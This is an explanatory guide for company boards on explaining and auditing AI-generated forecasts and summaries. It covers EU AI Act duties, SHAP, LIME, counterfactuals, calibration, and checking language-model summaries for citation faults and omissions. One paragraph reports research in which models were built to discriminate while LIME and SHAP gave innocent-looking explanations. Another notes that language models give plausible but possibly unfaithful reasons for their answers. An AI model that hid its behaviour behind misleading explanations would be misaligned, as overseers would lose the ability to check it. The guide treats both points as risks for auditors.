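| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role, on request, to a person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects |

Even where these duties apply, they do not require a complete audit trail. Under Article 12, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists exact contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A board could adapt this list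 for its summaries, but it would still have to add what the directors did. The six-month minimum is also short for company litigation. The Star case, for example, took more than three years to reach judgment.

These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were late. The rules in Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. They generally do not cover a system already in use on the relevant date until its design changes significantly. Article 86 is in a chapter that the postponement does not mention. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them start only in December 2027, so it probably has little practical effect before then.

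Most advice to a board will stay outside the high-risk rules even after those dates. Annex III does not include estimating whether an acquisition will pay off, summarising board papers or recommending how to vote. The rules can apply when the advice is about individual people. A board that uses AI to score candidates for chief executive is probably using a high-risk system, because recruitment is on the list. The manufacturer would probably be using one too if, after the purchase, it used a model to choose which of the rival's employees to dismiss. Article 86 would then entitle the affected employees to an explanation, but it gives directors no such right.

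Annex III also has exemptions for systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Providers can make this assessment themselves but must document it. Because the Act is concerned with those three kinds of harm, its high-risk rules may cover a program that filters trainee applications but do not cover a €40 million mistake. When a supplier assures a board that its software complies with the Act, the directors therefore learn very little about whether they can test the software's advice.

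One duty does apply to the manufacturer now. Companies that provide or deploy AI must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others who use it on their behalf, a group that plausibly includes directors. The Omnibus weakened this from a duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

### How much explanation each use needs

Phillips and colleagues accept that some AI systems need no explanation. Answering all five questions for every sentence that AI wrote or edited would also make the board pack longer, and directors began using AI because board packs were too long.

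A board can set the level of explanation and auditing by considering how much harm an error would do, how easily the company could reverse the decision, and how much the decision depends on the AI output. An error in an output that nobody relies on does no harm, even if the decision is a major one. To judge how much they rely on an output, directors can ask whether they would vote the same way without it. They should distrust a quick "yes", because people often underestimate how much a number they have already seen has influenced them.

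Using AI to tidy the minutes needs almost no explanation, because the secretary can compare the AI's version with her notes and easily correct it until the board approves it. The directors need to know only that she used AI and checked the result. It is more important that she keep the earlier draft for a while, because if the software changes "the board noted the proposal" to "the board approved the proposal", it has altered the legal record.

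A risk dashboard needs an intermediate level of explanation. Suppose the manufacturer's board sees a monthly screen that rates each supplier's risk of failure as green, amber or red. A wrong rating is usually easy to correct the next month. But a green rating can determine a decision by itself, because directors are unlikely to discuss a supplier that shows no warning. The board should have a standing note that defines the colours, gives the past rates of false alarms and missed failures, and lists what the data omits. When a rating turns red, or the board is about to drop a supplier because of it, managers should explain what changed the rating. TRAIBER.NRW also includes forecasts on internal dashboards among the outputs that companies must explain to management, though for business reasons.

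For the €40 million purchase, a named person needs to answer all five questions about both the estimate and the summary before the vote, and the audit trail needs to be complete. The stakes are high, and the company could not easily resell the rival for what it paid. If the board has also commissioned a valuation from an independent firm, the 68% estimate is only one piece of evidence among several, but the summary could still be decisive because some directors may have read nothing else.

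### Can human oversight replace explanation?

In 2025, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of 30 AI experts whether effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Explainability*, a repost of the two publishers' article, 77% of the panel disagreed that it does.

Most of the panel thought that oversight depends on explanation. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank argued that people who cannot see how a system reached its conclusion become "a rubber stamp". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that opacity can push reviewers into that role over time. The paper *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites critics who doubt that oversight works in practice and suspect that it may merely legitimise imperfect systems.

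The dissenters doubted that explanation is always possible. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy" because the systems have become so complex. Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki thought some modern systems were too complex for anyone to describe their behaviour clearly. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute agreed that oversight does not remove the need for explanation, but said that strong oversight and expertise become critical when an explanation isn't available.

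Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "full". Walsh and Roos are right that nobody can give a usable account of everything a large model computes, but directors can learn which documents it received and whether its recommendation changes when somebody mentions a lawsuit. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank came closest to this position, since he wanted people to specify what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose.

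The vote is weak evidence because the organisers chose the experts, and the statement the experts judged assumed that the oversight was already "effective", which is the point in doubt. The panel also could not establish that explanations stop people from rubber-stamping, and explanations might even encourage it. Douglas Hamilton of Nasdaq observed that people want explanations that "match our gut feel", and a director could accept bad advice more readily because the reasons sound familiar. The article warns companies against "explainability theater" and recommends comparing reviewers' rejection rates in use and in testing. If reviewers rejected 10% of outputs in testing but reject only 1% in use, they may have stopped checking.

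Oversight can sometimes replace explanation. People trust a thermometer without understanding its physics because others have tested it many times, and they can come to trust a model that makes thousands of sales forecasts a year in the same way. The manufacturer can't test its acquisition model like that because it has too few comparable deals. It could have somebody value the rival without seeing the 68% and then compare the results. That would be real oversight, but if the two valuations differed, the directors would need to know what each was based on before they could choose between them.

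## Explaining forecasts and scores

Before the finance director can explain the 68%, she has to find out what produced it. How hard that is depends on the kind of model her team built. TRAIBER.NRW calls a model interpretable if people can understand it from its structure alone. For other models, analysts have to apply an explanation technique afterwards. A model owner should consider an interpretable model first, because it may not need such a technique.

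### Models that people can read

A scorecard is among the simplest interpretable models. An invented one for acquisitions might have three questions:

| Question about the target company | Points if yes |
|---|---|
| Is the price below nine times its yearly earnings? | +2 |
| Do fewer than a quarter of its customers already buy from the manufacturer? | +1 |
| Is its debt more than three times its yearly earnings? | −1 |

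The rival gets a yes to all three questions and scores 2. If 65% of past deals with that score succeeded, the scorecard gives the purchase a 65% chance of success. A director can check the sum and see that no question covers the lawsuit.

A short decision tree is similarly easy to follow. An additive model is a little more complicated. It calculates a separate amount for each input, which can follow a curve, and adds up the amounts. For instance, debt might make no difference up to twice yearly earnings and do increasing harm after that. The finance team can show the whole model by drawing one curve per input.

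The best-known case for such models is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If the explanation is right for 90% of cases, a user cannot tell whether a given case is among the other 10%.

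Rudin also points to practical dangers with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know that it's left out.

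Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate, which Rudin calls a myth. Her main evidence is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. The software that found the rules looks for the list with the lowest value of

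share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build and explain a black box that predicted loan defaults. One team entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes. She suggests this may happen often because limited data usually allow many different models to fit about equally well, and a large enough group of good models probably includes a simple one. That justifies looking for a simple model but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

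Other researchers think that simpler models are sometimes less accurate. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) states the same about deep neural networks. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in recognising images. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful figures, which is what the manufacturer has. If its training data covers 300 past acquisitions in the industry, a complex model is unlikely to find much that a good scorecard would miss, and it can more easily mistake coincidences for patterns.

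Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing to build than black boxes, and that many organisations lack analysts who can build them. One of her policy proposals would still suit boards well. Under it, anyone who introduces a black box should report how accurate an interpretable model was on the same task. If an interpretable model such as a scorecard is just as accurate, the finance director has little reason to bring the board a black box.

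### Shapley values: dividing the forecast among its inputs

Suppose the finance team kept the complex model because it did slightly better than the scorecard. The team then needs a feature attribution, which divides the model's output among its inputs. The most widely used method, Lundberg and Lee's SHAP, is based on the Shapley value from game theory, a way to divide a group's earnings fairly among members who contributed different amounts.

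The model's three main inputs are A, the price relative to earnings; B, the customer overlap; and C, the target's debt. The rival's high profit margins enter through A, because they make €40 million a low price for its earnings. The finance team keeps every other assumption fixed, including interest rates, and calculates the chance of success for each combination of known inputs:

| Inputs known | Chance of success |
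|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A | 58% |
| B | 54% |
| C | 46% |
| A and B | 70% |
| A and C | 56% |
| B and C | 50% |
| A, B and C | 68% |

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so for an "unknown" input the software tries values from a set of past deals, called the background data, and averages the model's outputs. The 50% is the model's average output when all three of the rival's figures are unknown.

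The effect of an input depends on what the model already has. Adding the price to nothing raises the estimate from 50% to 58%, a gain of 8 points. Adding it after the other two raises the estimate from 50% to 68%, a gain of 18. The Shapley value handles this by averaging the gain over every order in which the inputs could arrive:

| Order of arrival | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
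|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +8 | +12 | −2 |
| A, C, B | +8 | +12 | −2 |
| B, A, C | +16 | +4 | −2 |
| B, C, A | +18 | +4 | −4 |
| C, A, B | +10 | +12 | −4 |
| C, B, A | +18 | +4 | −4 |
| Average | +13 | +8 | −3 |

The contributions sum to 18 points, exactly the rise from 50% to 68%. The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that group, and v is the model's estimate when it has only the inputs in the group. The sum runs over all such groups, and the factorials give the number of orders of arrival each group represents. The number of combinations doubles with each added input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

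Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a forecast as a sum of contributions, only SHAP has three properties. The contributions add up to the forecast, a missing input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The proof shows that SHAP divides up a forecast consistently, but it doesn't show that the forecast is any good.

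The averaging can also mislead directors. Without the information on customer overlap, the estimate is 56%, as the first table shows, but a director who sees +8 for customer overlap on a chart could easily assume it would be 60%. The two figures differ because price and customer overlap together add 8 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits those 8 points evenly between them. When two inputs interact like this, the finance team should show the estimate with each one left out in turn, beside the contributions.

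### LIME: a simple model near one case

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It assumes that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case, just as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. The software works in four steps:

1. It creates many altered versions of the case.
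2. It runs the original model on each version.
3. It gives more weight to the versions that are closest to the real case.
4. It fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using only a few inputs, and reports the weights as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z is an altered version of the case, π(z) is its closeness to the real case, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

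The eight estimates for the purchase show how LIME can differ from SHAP. Suppose the analyst defines closeness so narrowly that only four versions count (the real case and the three versions that each lack one input). The fitted weights are then +18 for price, +12 for customer overlap and −2 for debt, compared with SHAP's +13, +8 and −3. They differ because SHAP averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs can be added, while this version of LIME measures the effect of removing one input from the complete case. The simple model also gives 40% when no input is known, although the real model gives 50%, so it is accurate only near the rival's actual figures.

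Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful simple explanation may exist if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They recommend measuring how well the simple model matches the original on the altered versions, and an analyst should report that figure with the weights. They also thought that the weighting made LIME fairly robust to chance in the sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations that users should not overlook. The finance team can check whether the weights are stable by running LIME 20 times with different random samples and a few definitions of closeness. If debt lowers the estimate in half of the runs and raises it in the others, the team should not report debt's weight.

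### Counterfactuals: what would change the answer

A counterfactual explanation may suit directors better because it is close to the questions they already ask. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have got one with £45,000. They designed the method to help people understand automated decisions that affect them, contest those decisions or get a better result next time.

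Suppose the manufacturer's board has decided to consider only deals with at least a 60% chance of success. The finance team could then report that the estimate would have been 59% at a price of €44 million instead of €40 million. The directors can easily use this in a negotiation because it shows how far the price can rise before the purchase fails their own test.

To find such a statement, software searches for an altered case x′ that produces the target output y′ and stays as close as possible to the real case x. Wachter and colleagues minimise

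λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the model's output is from the target, and d measures how far the altered case is from the real one. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

Which change is nearest depends heavily on how the analyst measures distance. The price increase, from 8 to 8.8 times yearly earnings, is a change of 0.8. Suppose the estimate would also drop just below 60% if interest rates were half a percentage point higher, a change of 0.5. In raw numbers, the interest rate change is smaller. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies. If that deviation is 2 for the price multiple and 1 for interest rates, the distances become 0.4 for price and 0.5 for interest rates, so the price change is nearest.

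Their own tests show that the wrong distance measure can produce impossible results. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what each student would need for an average prediction. With raw distances, a student with a previous grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, but the usual American scale ends at about 4. With scaled distances, the same student could keep the 2.7 average but would have needed to raise an entrance test score from 18.3 to 34.9.

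A counterfactual also leaves out any factor it did not need to change. If the report mentions only the price, the directors cannot conclude that debt is unimportant. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several different counterfactuals. For the purchase, the team could give one each for price, interest rates and debt. The team should also check that each altered case is possible, because the method changes one figure and holds the others constant. For example, a rival that sold a factory to repay its debt would also have lower earnings.

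### Correlated inputs and the choice of baseline

Indebted companies often sell cheaply, so price and debt probably move together in the manufacturer's data. But SHAP software can combine the rival's low price with another company's debt. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes a common version of SHAP as combining values from the case with values from rows of background data, and LIME as changing each input independently. Both methods can create companies unlike almost any real one. The model was not trained on such companies, but its predictions for them still affect the explanation.

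Lundberg and Lee state this assumption. Their exact definition averages the forecast over cases that share the known inputs, and they assume independent inputs as a shortcut. The exact version can also mislead. If debt reliably indicates a low price, debt gets some of the credit even in a model that never uses it.

An analyst can check the contributions of strongly correlated inputs by grouping them and treating each group as a single input. When price and debt are grouped for the purchase, they contribute +10, which equals the sum of their separate contributions, and customer overlap stays at +8. If a group's contribution differs widely from the sum of its separate contributions, the board paper should show only the group's figure.

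The choice of baseline can change an explanation even more. A simple model might take 5 points off its estimate for each extra year of earnings in the price. In such a model, an input's SHAP contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average in the comparison group. The rival costs 8 times earnings. If the comparison group is all past deals, which averaged 10 times, the price contributes +10 points. If the analyst uses only domestic deals, which averaged 7 times, it contributes −5. The price looks like a strength in the first case and a weakness in the second, although the model and its estimate are the same. A contribution means little unless the paper states the comparison group, and the finance team should test a second reasonable group before calling any input a strength.

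The way analysts prepare the data can also change which inputs an explanation ranks as most important. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied a model that predicts income from US census data. For one person, age was the most important input. When they grouped ages into 12 equal bands without changing the model, age fell to fifth place. In some cases its rank moved by as many as 20 places. An analyst could group ages like this for ordinary reasons, so the audit trail needs to record how the team prepared each input for the explanation.

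### Mistaking an attribution for a cause

The −3 for debt describes the model's calculation. It doesn't mean the purchase would become three points safer if the rival repaid its loans. In past deals, high debt may have been common among badly managed companies, and repaying a loan doesn't make a company better managed. A director who wants to know whether repayment would help needs other evidence, such as what happened when earlier buyers paid off a target's debts.

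An explanation can also be wrong about the model. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race and accused COMPAS of depending on race. In her view, COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. The simple model could then use race to predict COMPAS's scores quite well, even though COMPAS doesn't use it. Rudin would rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

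Counterfactuals have the same limit. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual describes what a system believes, which may not reflect reality. They compare this to trusting someone for being a Capricorn. The counterfactual that this trust would be lost if the person were a Virgo is correct, even though the belief behind it is silly.

### When methods disagree or somebody manipulates them

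Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always used several methods on the same forecast, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement, they meant that the methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Almost none of them compared the raw numbers, because the methods use different scales. By these standards, SHAP and the narrow version of LIME agree completely about the purchase, because both rank price first, customer overlap second and debt third, with the same signs.

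Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which had only seven inputs. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a loan dataset with 20 inputs, and was at least as strong for neural networks as for a simple statistical model. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, so disagreement isn't inevitable.

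The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen practitioners and academics and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A finance team under time pressure might choose the chart that matches its proposal. To prevent this, the team should choose the method, baseline and data preparation before it sees any results. It should then run a second method and tell the board about any difference in the order or sign of the main inputs.

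*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Agreement would make the charts less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so it doesn't prove that either is faithful.

A model's builder can also make its explanations misleading on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated by race or gender while both methods produced innocent-looking explanations. This was possible because the altered cases that LIME and SHAP generate look so different from real data. A board is more likely to encounter a manager's enthusiasm than deliberate deception, but it cannot rely on either method to certify a model from a supplier who has something to hide. Testing the model's forecasts on real cases is safer because it does not depend on artificial ones.

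### Calibration and prediction intervals

SHAP would produce an equally tidy chart for a worthless model. If the finance team trained a model on past deals after shuffling the outcomes, its forecasts would be useless, but the contributions would still add up. To decide whether to believe the 68%, a director needs to know how well the model has forecast deals it was not trained on.

A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it forecasts. Suppose the finance team kept 60 other deals out of the training data and sorted them by forecast:

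| Forecast | Number of deals | Average forecast | Deals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 32% | 7 (35%) |
| Middle | 20 | 50% | 9 (45%) |
| High | 20 | 68% | 14 (70%) |

The model looks well calibrated, because each group's success rate is close to its average forecast. But forecasts can be calibrated and still be no help in choosing between deals. Half of the 60 deals succeeded, so giving every deal a 50% chance would also have been calibrated.

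The Brier score measures both qualities. For each deal, the analyst subtracts the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the forecast and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A forecast of 50% for every deal scores 0.25. The manufacturer's model scores about 0.23 if each deal is assigned its group's average forecast. This improvement is small and, over 60 deals, could easily be luck. A director who saw this result would probably treat the 68% as a weak reason to buy. An attribution chart could not have shown this. The result also weakens the case for using a complex model instead of the scorecard.

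A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual result in a stated share of cases. The 68% is the chance that the purchase reaches the required return, and it doesn't show how far the purchase might fall short. Suppose the required return is 8% a year and the model's central forecast is 10.3%, with a 90% prediction interval from about 2% to 19%. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve, this matches a 68% chance of reaching 8%. On a €40 million purchase, the low end would be about €0.8 million a year, compared with the required €3.2 million. The team can estimate such a range from the errors on the 60 test deals, then check later whether about nine in ten new results fall inside their intervals.

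A track record can also mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism, and was right on 94% of test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The test messages came from the same collection as the training messages, so testing did not reveal the problem. Even Rudin accepts that explanations can catch such errors. She cites a medical model that used the word "portable" on X-ray images, which described the equipment rather than the patient's condition. She thinks an interpretable model or an added explanation would have exposed the error.

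Attribution is therefore most useful for finding suspicious inputs, and the finance team should check for these before the paper goes to the board. The track record usually matters more to the directors, provided that the test deals resemble the one they are considering. If only four of the 60 test deals cost more than €20 million, the board paper should include that fact.

### One page for the board

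The finance director could put the following page in the board pack. All the figures are invented.

> The finance team's model estimates a 68% chance that buying the rival for €40 million will return at least 8% a year. It does not estimate what the rival is worth. The finance director presents this figure as her own advice. The model was trained on 300 acquisitions in the industry and gives an average deal 50%. The rival's low price, at eight times yearly earnings, adds 13 points, its small customer overlap with us adds 8, and its debt subtracts 3. These points describe the model's calculation and do not show what would make the purchase succeed. Without the customer figures, the estimate would be 56%. It would fall just below the board's 60% minimum if the price were €44 million or interest rates were half a percentage point higher, and to 51% if rates were one point higher. We tested the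 model on 60 other deals, only four of which cost more than €20 million. Of the 20 with similar forecasts, 14 succeeded. Overall, the model did only slightly better than giving every deal a 50% chance, and the difference may be luck. The central forecast is a return of 10% a year, and in nine cases out of ten we would expect between 2% and 19%. The model does not account for the lawsuit against the rival, any customer's plans to leave, or anything that has happened since its data end in June. An analyst outside the deal team checked the inputs and reran the model. A second explanation method ranked the three inputs in the same order, and a simple three-question scorecard gives the purchase 65%.

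## Explaining summaries and recommendations written by language models

The finance director's page explains the 68%, but directors will also read the language model's summary of the 400-page pack. Suppose the summary recommends approval "mainly because the rival's high profit margins make €40 million a low price". Any director can follow that sentence, while most would struggle with a Shapley value, but it may not be faithful to how the model reached its recommendation.

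### Why a fluent reason is not a record

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token from all the text so far, then picks one. When a director asks why it recommended approval, the model answers in the same way, by writing a likely continuation of the text, which now includes the board pack, the recommendation and her question. It has no log of the earlier calculation to look up. Traces of that calculation may influence the new answer, but the answer may not report them, and developers train models to give answers that people like.

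The company secretary can test whether the model will justify a recommendation it didn't make. She copies the conversation, changes "approve" to "reject" in the recommendation, and asks the model to explain its advice. If it gives fluent reasons for rejecting the purchase, it is justifying the text in the conversation, regardless of who wrote it.

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (University of Copenhagen), Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model's decision process from its plausibility, which is whether it seems coherent to people. Directors can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but not faithfulness. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests.

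However, much of a summary can be tested without knowing how the model produced it. The table lists the main techniques. Most companies use a hosted model, which runs on a supplier's computers and is used over the internet.

| Technique | What it can establish | Main cost | Possible with a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to passages | Where a reader should look for support | Setting up the software | Yes |
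| Checking each claim | Whether the pack supports what the summary states | About three hours for 60 claims, at three minutes each | Yes |
| Checking for omissions | Whether the summary includes the facts that matter | Somebody has to read the pack | Yes |
| Asking for reasons | Which arguments the model can offer | Seconds | Yes |
| Reading the model's written reasoning | Some of the influences on the answer | Minutes to hours | Only if the supplier shows it; many show a shortened version |
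| Rerunning with one change | Whether that change affects the output | Dozens of runs and careful editing | Yes, while the same version is available |
| Inspecting the model's internals | Which parts of the calculation affect the output | Specialists and full access to the model | Generally no |

### Citations to passages in the pack

Many document assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. The software divides the pack into passages, searches for those that seem relevant to the request, and gives them to the language model with an instruction to cite them. The search can cause omissions. If it doesn't return page 312, which describes a lawsuit against the rival, the model never receives that page. For a summary of the whole pack, it is safer to give the model every page, if they fit within its input limit.

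A useful citation takes the reader to the exact sentence. If a citation names only the "legal report", a director has to search 60 pages. Hosted services can provide precise citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a feature from the AI company Anthropic that links each statement to specific characters in the source document.

Onweller and colleagues, who work at PwC, also tested such citations. They had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with links, then used another AI model to compare each statement with the page it cited. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported only 39% to 77% of the statements. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 steps to 150, the share of supported statements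 fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The problem is probably smaller for a board pack than these percentages suggest. The models had to search the open web, whereas a pack is a fixed set of documents. The scoring was also strict. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it, so some sentences may have failed because they were checked against a source cited only for a later sentence. Other work still finds that real sources often don't fully support the claims they are cited for. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on biomedical research questions, 37.4% of 4,649 genuine citations fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper.

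*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models and found no significant relationship between how often they cited sources and how accurate they were. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and ranked third.

A citation can also be correct without being faithful. Suppose the language model reproduces the rival's revenue from a news article in its training data, then cites a page of the pack that happens to give the same figure. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) calls this citation correct but unfaithful. A director who only wants to know the revenue can ignore the distinction, because the page confirms the number. It matters when she wants to know whether the recommendation was based on the pack.

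### Checking each claim against its source

To check a summary, a reader first splits it into claims that can be true or false separately. For example, "The rival has little debt and increased its sales by 12%" contains two claims. The reader then looks for the passage in the source that supports each claim.

The pack supports 57 of the 60 claims in the manufacturer's summary, or 95%. Of the other three, one gives the rival's sales growth as 12%, but only the rival's largest division grew that fast. Another gives yearly savings of €2 million but omits the pack's condition that a factory must close first. The third gives the wrong year for a supply contract. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten types of error in summaries of financial text, including all three of these. The list also includes attributing facts to the wrong company, inventing causes, and dropping a "not".

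The secretary should show the directors the three failed claims along with the 95% figure. A wrong contract year may be harmless, but the missing condition changes what the savings are worth.

Software can do the first check. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight language models as checkers on a deliberately difficult set, in which only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims. The models scored between 0.649 and 0.750 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. An expensive checker may therefore be no better than a cheap one. A person should still check any claim about price, debt, legal risk or conditions. *From Tokens to Semantics* reduces the risk of missing an error by using two independent AI judgements and flagging the summary if either identifies a problem. This produces more false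 alarms, each of which takes the secretary a few minutes.

Error rates in recent studies vary widely. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on 510 contracts. Even when a model found the right clause, it got the content wrong 51% to 57% of the time. In a field test of a Korean financial assistant described in *K-FinHallu* (2026), human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers as faulty in some way. Experts examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed that 224 contained invented or contradictory content, which implies a rate of about 22% across all the answers.

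A claim can also be true and still have no traceable source. NashNova Research's *AgenticFinBench* (2026) gave AI systems 230 financial questions based on real requests. Its auditors looked for each claim in the system's trace, which records the documents, search results and calculations the system used. If that evidence wasn't enough, they checked the claim against outside sources. They counted a claim as a hallucination only if it was missing from the trace and other evidence contradicted it. Across the 18 systems tested, between 43% and 91% of the claims missing from the trace turned out to be true. Such claims wouldn't mislead the manufacturer's directors, but an auditor couldn't establish where they came from.

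A board can't apply any of these rates to its own summaries. The rates measure different things (clauses, answers, claims) in documents of different difficulty, and they also depend on the software that controls how a model searches and uses tools. In *AgenticFinBench*, the choice of software accounted for 28.6% of the variation in true but untraceable claims, compared with 8.8% for the choice of model. Suppliers who advertise that their product runs on the newest model are therefore describing the less important factor.

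### Checking for what is missing

Even if all 60 claims had passed, the summary could still have left out the lawsuit. Readers cannot find an omission by checking citations, because citations are attached only to sentences that appear in the summary. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, make the same point about software that checks whether a source supports a text. Such software would give a score of 100% to a summary consisting of one accurate sentence.

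To find what the summary omits, somebody has to read the full pack. An analyst outside the deal team reads all 400 pages and lists the material facts, meaning those that could change a director's vote, the price or the conditions of the deal. She does this before seeing the summary, so that it can't influence her list. She lists 50 facts, and the summary includes 41 of them (82%).

Seven of the nine missing facts are minor, but the other two could affect what the purchase really costs. A customer is suing the rival for €5 million (page 312), and the rival's pension scheme is €2 million short (page 268). If the manufacturer had to pay both in full, the purchase would in effect cost €47 million. According to the finance director's page, the chance of success is already just below the board's 60% minimum at a price of €44 million, so these two omissions could change the decision, though the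 three unsupported claims probably could not.

*OmitEHR* (2026), a paper on summaries of hospital records, divides this check into two judgements: whether a fact belongs in the summary, and whether it is there. Software can help more with the second. The OmitEHR system learned what belongs in a summary from many summaries that clinicians had written. A manufacturer that buys a company every few years has no comparable set of examples, so a person has to decide what is material.

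The analyst may miss facts too, and comparing her list with a second reader's gives a rough estimate of how many. Suppose the second reader independently lists 45 facts, 36 of which are also on her list. If she found the same 80% share of all the material facts, there are about 62 of them, and the two readers together have listed 59. That leaves about three that neither reader listed. This estimate is probably low, because both readers are likely to skim the same appendices.

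The best evidence on long documents suggests that omission is the more common failure. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *GAVEL*, had 12 models summarise 100 American civil rights lawsuits and compared the summaries with those of legal experts, using a checklist of 26 items such as the parties and the remedies sought. About 67% of the checklist details in summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer, matched the experts' details, but its summaries included only 55% of the details that the experts had. For ten of the 12 models, the gap between these two measures was at least ten points. The first measure can understate accuracy, because a true detail that the expert left out counts against the model. Omissions were especially severe for settlements and related cases, which a buyer would want to know about.

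The lawsuits ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, and most models did worse on the longer ones. At 450 words a page, the manufacturer's pack would come to roughly 240,000 tokens. The models in this test date from 2025, so the 55% is probably out of date for the best current systems. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) asked 35 models trap questions about long documents and found that most invented answers more often as the documents grew.

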